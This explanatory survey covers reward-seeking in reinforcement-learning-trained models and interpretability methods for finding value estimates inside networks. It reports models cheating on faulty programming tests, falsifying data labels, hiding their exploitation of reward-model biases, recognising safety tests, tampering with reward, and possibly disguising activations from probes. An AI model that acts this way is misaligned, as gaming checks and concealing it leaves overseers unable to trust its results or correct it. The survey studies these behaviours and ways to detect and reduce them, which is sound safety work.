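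A model doesn't have to think about reward to earn it. It could learn a separate trick for each training task. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to ask when reasoning about reward would win out. If p is the share of attempts that involve such reasoning, the model works roughly like the replicator equation from biology:

rate of change of p ∝ p(1 − p)(S₁ − S₂)

A fraction p of attempts reason about reward and have average success S₁, while the rest have average success S₂. If p is only 1%, it grows slowly even when S₁ is higher than S₂. Meanwhile, the skills for doing the task directly improve with practice, and if S₂ reaches S₁, p stops growing.

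Training on a variety of tasks can favor reasoning about the grader over task-specific tricks, because what a model learns in one task may carry over to others. Suppose a trick learned in one task helps in no other, while practice at working out what a grader rewards in one task gives a fifth of the benefit in every other. With a single task, each gets 1 unit of practice. With 50 tasks, the trick still gets 1 unit, while reasoning about the grader gets the equivalent of 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8 units.

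The argument assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills. Commenters question both assumptions. A model may find the best strategies more readily through task-specific habits, and reasoning about a grader may be wasted effort if the model still has to learn each task. The argument's simplified model also leaves out the possibility that getting better at direct attempts at a task improves reward-seeking attempts too, which would make reward-seeking more likely to win out.

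Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments like this one quantitatively. The researchers checked it against several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. If so, training an agent on a wider range of situations, the usual remedy when it learns the wrong goal, could make reward seeking worse.

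### A grader inside the policy

The promise experiment resembles the test in which researchers spoil a food and see whether an animal still works for it. Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about reward, without further rewarding it for breaking or keeping promises. A policy made up only of fixed habits would have behaved the same in both conditions. The late checkpoint changed its behaviour, much like a planner whose reward model has been updated. No reward model was running, so the policy's weights must have held both the belief about the grader and the tendency to act on it.

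Other work shows that a policy can hold such beliefs. Marks and colleagues (2025), as cited by Højmark and colleagues, taught a model about invented biases in reward models and found that it then acted on them. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model that exploits reward-model biases and hides that it does so. Researchers trained these models to behave this way, but Anthropic reports that in Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

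Deleting the reward model before deployment removes one target for tampering, but not the policy's learned tendency to seek a grader's approval. Such a policy might try to score well with whatever it identifies as its grader, including a test or a monitor. It can also be wrong about what the grader rewards. OpenAI describes how a model could recognise a safety test but conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. By the end of one training run, the models' reasoning had become so elaborate that researchers sometimes couldn't tell whether a model thought it was in training.

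This makes good test results harder to trust. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra mentioned that it might be in a test in 41% to 51% of samples. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that the low rate wasn't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

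No published study seems to have trained the same language model with and without a critic, or with an explicit and an implicit reward model, and then measured tampering or reward-seeking. The nearest comparison is probably by Xu and colleagues (2024), who found that DPO can favour answers unlike any in its training pairs, and that PPO did better on dialogue and programming tasks. They measured the quality of the answers but did not test for tampering or reward-seeking.

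The design could plausibly matter. GRPO rewards every token in a successful answer, which might strengthen stray reasoning about graders more than PPO does. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, so the policy can't discover a new hack by trying it during training. But these are guesses, and we can't test them by comparing existing results because the models also differ in size, tasks and earlier training.

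## Finding value representations inside trained networks

GRPO trains a language model without a critic, and developers usually discard PPO's critic before deploying the model. A model trained either way could still contain a value estimate if its policy network learned to compute one. Researchers look for such estimates in a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. If they found one that guided the model's choices, they might be able to tell what the model pursues, or change it.

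### Probing, ablation and steering

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each token, every layer outputs a hidden state, which is a list of several thousand numbers called coordinates.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict something from a network's hidden state, such as whether the finished answer will be correct. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the hidden state contains that information. The network may never use the information, though, and a complex probe may compute much of the prediction itself rather than read it from the hidden state.

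Researchers use ablation to test whether a network needs particular coordinates of its hidden state. They remove those coordinates, usually by setting them to zero, and measure what the network can no longer do. Removing enough coordinates will hurt performance on almost any task, so researchers also ablate other coordinates for comparison.

Steering adds a direction, v, to the hidden state:

h ← h + s·v

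Steering adds a vector v, scaled by a number s, to a network's hidden state. A common way to find v is to average the hidden states from two kinds of text and subtract one average from the other. If adding v changes the network's behaviour, then v can influence that behaviour, but a large s may also put the network in a state it would never reach by itself.

To test whether a network acts on a value estimate, researchers would have to raise the estimate for one option, change nothing else about the options, and see whether the network chooses that option more often.

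### A value estimate in under 1% of coordinates

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, start from an equation for an ideal policy that balances reward against randomness:

log π(a|s) = [Q(s, a) − V(s)] / τ

Here τ sets how random the policy is. The equation suggests that a capable policy may encode values, though Xu and colleagues offer it as motivation rather than proof. The probabilities determine only the differences between values. With τ = 1, for example, two actions have probabilities of 73% and 27% whether their Q-values are 1 and 0 or 101 and 100.

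A probe learned to estimate value from the hidden states of one layer at a time, using TD learning. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a partial answer was the chance that the model would reach the correct final answer from there.

The researchers then removed the coordinates with the smallest probe weights. With less than 1% of the coordinates left, the probe predicted success about as well as before. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 1% of a layer's 3,584 coordinates is about 36.

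The probe's predictions were only moderately accurate before the model had written any of its answer. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a question the model will get right above one it will get wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe averaged 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks, compared with 0.52 for asking the models how confident they were. Question length alone reached 0.62, and it beat the probe on both benchmarks for the smallest model, so the probe may partly be detecting how hard the question looks. By the end of the answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

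### What happens without these coordinates

The main ablation experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already had reinforcement learning on mathematics. It solved 75.2% of MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Xu and colleagues zeroed 1% of the coordinates in a single layer and tested it again:

| Layer | Value coordinates | Random coordinates | Coordinates from a next-token probe | Coordinates chosen by Wanda |
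|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 73.4% |

The next-token probe had the same design but learned to predict text instead of success. Zeroing the parts selected by Wanda, a standard method for finding the important parts of a network, did substantial damage in layer 3, though much less than zeroing the value coordinates.

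The researchers also tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning. Zeroing the value coordinates in layer 2 lowered accuracy from 93.0% to 52.8% on school math problems and from 82.2% to 66.2% on science questions. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. These results fit the idea that the coordinates carry information about success, but they could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the ablation slightly corrupted every token. That would harm math more because a math solution can run to hundreds of tokens, while a factual answer may need only a few.

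Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. A probe trained on different answers might select different coordinates. The selected coordinates may also overlap with ones that have unusually large activations, which many parts of a network can depend on. To check this, they tested four sets of coordinates that earlier work had linked to outsized activations or weights. The most damaging set lowered MATH500 accuracy to 65.8%, compared with 37.0% for the value coordinates. However, they ran this check only in layer 2, and the 1.2% accuracy in layer 5 looks more like general damage to the model than the loss of only its ability to track how well it is doing.

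They haven't tested models with more than 32 billion parameters, or tasks where correctness is hard to score, such as open-ended writing. They thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication but don't report its results.

### Coordinates that track TD errors

Xu and colleagues also looked for TD errors. To estimate the value at the end of each paragraph, they had the model finish the solution from that point several times and took the share of correct answers. If that share rises from 40% to 90% over a paragraph, the TD error is about +0.5. They kept only paragraphs with a change of more than 0.3 and trained a second probe to predict the TD errors.

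A small set of coordinates again did about as well as the whole hidden state. The researchers call them dopamine neurons, after the disputed theory that dopamine carries a TD error. The signal was fairly weak, with an average rank correlation of 0.28 across the layers of the 7-billion-parameter model, where 1 would be perfect. In the paper's examples, one coordinate peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a mistake.

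Zeroing the top 20% of value coordinates in earlier layers moved these peaks and dips, while zeroing a random 20% hardly affected them. That suggests a link between the two sets, but removing just 1% of the value coordinates can severely impair the model, so changes in later layers are not surprising.

The signal was still useful for search. Using the probe to choose among four possible continuations at each paragraph gave an average MATH500 accuracy of 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random and 67.3% for asking the model which continuation was correct.

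### Predicting success and wanting it

A model can represent its chance of success without choosing actions because they raise that chance, just as people can expect to fail an exam without wanting to fail. In some of the rat experiments, a drug made a cue more attractive to the rat without changing what the rat predicted, so prediction and motivation can be separate in brains too.

The researchers also chose what the probe would predict. They gave correct answers a reward of 1, so the probe found coordinates that predict correctness. If they had rewarded long answers instead, the probe might have found coordinates that predict length, but that would not show that the model valued length.

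The information also doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning. The original Qwen model and two versions trained with reinforcement learning shared about 45% of their top 1% of value coordinates, compared with about 1% expected by chance. This information is useful even for predicting text, because a solution that is going wrong tends to continue differently from one that is going well.

Ablation can't show whether the model acts on the estimate, because removing the estimate makes the model worse at everything that depends on it. Xu and colleagues suggest steering the coordinates as a next step. They also suggest that a gap between a model's internal estimate and its behaviour might show that the model is adapting to a test, but they haven't tried this.

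### Mazes, Sokoban and chess

Game-playing networks are easier to study because researchers can see every move and know which moves lead to success. In 2023, Mini and colleagues examined a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. They identified eleven channels (grids of activations laid out like the maze) that tracked the cheese's position rather than the value of reaching it. Editing these channels partly redirected the agent, but no single edit gave full control because the network represented the goal in several places.

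In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several studies examine DRC networks, which learn the game by model-free reinforcement learning and process each position several times before moving. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes to find representations of where the agent and the boxes will go, then edits those representations in levels that contain a shortcut. There is also evidence of planning in a DRC network with only one layer.

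*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that editing the network's predicted box movements changes how the boxes actually move, which is strong evidence that the network uses the plan. The network sometimes starts with one plan and switches to another, but the researchers found no sign that it holds several plans at once or compares their values.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) suggests how a network could do without such a comparison. Some of its channels represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, and the network builds a plan by extending these activations from square to square. When a path meets an obstacle, negative activation spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can form. The network can therefore abandon a bad plan without scoring the whole plan. Giving it extra computing time by showing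 it the first position ten times raises its solve rate by 4.7%.

Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that a probe could read the best move two turns ahead from the policy network of the chess program Leela, with 92% accuracy on selected puzzles. This too is evidence that the network looks ahead, not that it contains a value estimate researchers could edit.

### Signals of reward in language models

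Language models may compute something like TD errors when a prompt contains a reinforcement learning problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B three simple tasks of this kind. The model learned from the rewards in the prompt, with no change to its weights. The researchers analysed it with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a longer list in which only a few entries are active at a time. Some entries closely matched TD errors, and changing them affected the model's later TD errors and Q-values. This is better causal evidence than a probe alone can give, but it concerns rewards in the prompt, not the rewards used to train the model.

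*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* trained models in a maze of emotionally neutral emoji, rewarding some moves and punishing others. It then extracted one direction from rewarded paths and another from punished ones, and the two were nearly opposite. Steering with the punishment direction outside the maze made models describe themselves more negatively, refuse more requests, express more uncertainty and repeatedly backtrack in their reasoning.

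The researchers interpret the axis as a measure of how well or badly things are going for the model, relative to its goals. These effects also appeared in models that had never trained in the maze, so reinforcement learning seems to have used an existing representation instead of creating one. Tests of whether the models had come to like the rewarded emoji in other settings gave unclear results.

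Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing choice in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They extracted directions for 171 emotion words from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written. They also asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which included formatting data and helping someone commit fraud. They used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the measure of relative strength used in chess.

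Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. If two activities had started with equal ratings, the model's chance of choosing the steered one would rise from 50% to about 77% with "blissful" or fall to about 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.85 with how well each emotion had predicted the model's original preferences.

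These directions therefore influence the model's preferences as well as representing them. But a feeling of bliss is not an estimate of future reward, and the model only stated its preferences without acting to satisfy them. Steering might also change the model's understanding of what an activity involves.

### Inside reward models

Reward models are easier to interpret in one respect, because researchers know which output is the reward. Many calculate it as a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, so researchers can see how much each number contributes. In 2025, Shuyi Zhang and colleagues combined a reward model with a sparse autoencoder so that the score becomes a weighted sum of features that people can interpret. A developer could then see how much of a score came from politeness, for example, and reduce that feature's weight.

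This helps only while the reward model is still in use. The sum also explains the reward model's score, but not what the policy learned from it.

### Writing a goal into the critic

Byrnes has proposed using access to a critic to give an agent a goal. The plan is for a model-based agent that judges plans by the value of the concepts in them, and it has four steps:

1. Train the agent until it understands a concept such as human flourishing, but stop before it can undermine its developers' plans.
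2. Find the activations for that concept, perhaps by recording which ones appear when people in videos say the words.
3. Check with other interpretability methods that these activations really represent the concept.
4. Edit the critic to give them a very high value, perhaps with everything else set to zero.

Byrnes compares this to someone whose hero says the moon is wonderful. The person comes to love the moon, and then moon posters and the idea of going there. The same could happen to an agent if its critic adds up the values of the concepts a plan activates. For example, if the concept of flourishing has a value of 100 and everything else has a value of 0, a plan that activates flourishing at a strength of 0.8 scores 80.

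However, the agent may have learned a slightly different concept. If the activations represent people talking about flourishing, a plan to make more videos about it could activate them at 0.9 and score 90. Developers would have to notice this before the edit, because afterwards the agent would judge any correction by the wrong concept. One critic of the plan compares this to someone who mistakes a paper circle on the ceiling for the moon and then protects the paper. Byrnes thinks an agent that understood the difference wouldn't deliberately deceive itself, but accepts that an agent could start with the wrong concept.

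Some goals, such as being sincerely helpful, are especially hard to locate. Developers can't find this concept just by watching the agent act helpfully, because an agent that was pretending would behave the same way. Flourishing is easier to locate because the agent can learn about it by watching people.

Setting everything else to zero causes a different problem, because a real agent can't plan far enough ahead to work out that charging its battery eventually helps people flourish. Unlike a perfect planner, it needs to place some value on useful steps. Byrnes suggests letting the agent relearn these values after the edit, but the steps could then become goals themselves. The hope is that they would always be worth less to the agent than flourishing. A fixed concept may also stop making sense as the world changes, which is one of the dangers of freezing an agent's values.

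Byrnes calls the plan mediocre and doesn't claim that it would work. It also needs a critic that the agent consults when it chooses, so developers would have to find something equivalent inside the policy for most language models.

### Retargeting a search

In 2022, John Wentworth proposed a similar idea, "retargeting the search", that doesn't need a critic. If a trained network contains a general search process, it should have some internal representation of what it is searching for. Developers could find this target and replace it with the goal they want, expressed in the network's own concepts.

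The proposal assumes that the network has learned a concept close to the one people mean, and that its search has a goal which can be replaced without breaking the rest. The studies of games give mixed support for the second assumption. Editing the cheese channels only partly redirected the maze agent, because the network contained several copies of the goal. In the Sokoban network, the plan is easy to find, but the aim of getting boxes onto targets may be built into the way the network extends plans, with no separate goal to edit. These are small networks with simple tasks, and a more general agent might keep its goals more separate from its search because it needs to switch between them.

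### Removing the value of reward itself

A designer could use the same access to remove a goal. For example, if a robot's critic has begun to assign value to the reward button, the designer could find the robot's concept of the button and set its value to zero.

The value might not stay at zero if learning continues. In the earlier candy example, a reward of 12 left candy with a value of 11 and the brain signal with a value of 1. If the designer resets the signal's value to 0, the next candy gives an error of 12 − 11 = 1, and splitting this equally between candy and the signal raises the signal's value to 0.5. The designer would have to keep resetting the value or block updates to it.

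The edit also does not remove the robot's other reasons to want the button. Its reward model may still predict a high reward for pressing the button, and controlling the button would still let the robot protect its other values.

An internal signal also becomes less reliable if developers train the model to make the signal look good. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) warn against this in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* because capable models can learn to disguise their activations. They use their own probes only after training.

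### Edits that change hacking

Meek and colleagues looked for a direction in the open model Qwen3.5-27B that distinguishes deciding to hack from declining to. They collected transcripts of the model working on programming tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. They then compared passages where it planned a hack with passages where it refused one.

One of their methods, activation capping, intervenes only when the hidden state goes too far in the hacking direction:

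h ← h − max(0, p − τ)v

Here p measures how far the hidden state points along v, and τ is now a threshold. If τ is 2, the method subtracts 3 when p is 5 and does nothing when p is 1.

Without intervention, the model hacked 27% of the impossible tasks and solved 75% of the original ones. Capping reduced hacking to 3% or less with no significant loss of ability. Adding a separately optimised direction to every token of the model's reasoning worked best, reducing hacking to 0% and raising the solve rate to 82%. Putting written principles against hacking in the prompt reduced hacking to 2%, though the researchers expect this to be less reliable in long tasks. They tested only one model. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) applies similar steering to agents, but presents it as a way to study hacking, not as a complete remedy.

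According to Anthropic's summary of the emotion study (2026), steering with the "desperate" emotion direction also made Claude cheat more often on impossible programming tasks, while steering with "calm" made it cheat less. Sometimes the model's writing showed no sign of the added desperation and stayed methodical as it cheated.

None of these experiments shows that editing an internal value estimate changes reward tampering. Meek and colleagues edited a direction for hacking, and Anthropic edited representations of emotions. Both measured how often models cheated on tests, not whether they interfered with their reward process. Suppressing Claude Fable 5's representation of its grader comes closer to the reward process, but that representation isn't a value estimate either.

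An agent like those in REALab would allow a direct test, because it often tampers and its tampering is easy to measure. Researchers could look for an internal value estimate that rises as the agent approaches the blocks that store its feedback, then lower that estimate without changing the agent's value estimate for apples. If the agent tampered less but kept collecting apples, and random edits of the same size had no such effect, the estimate would be one cause of the tampering. Training the agent further would then show whether the estimate rises again.
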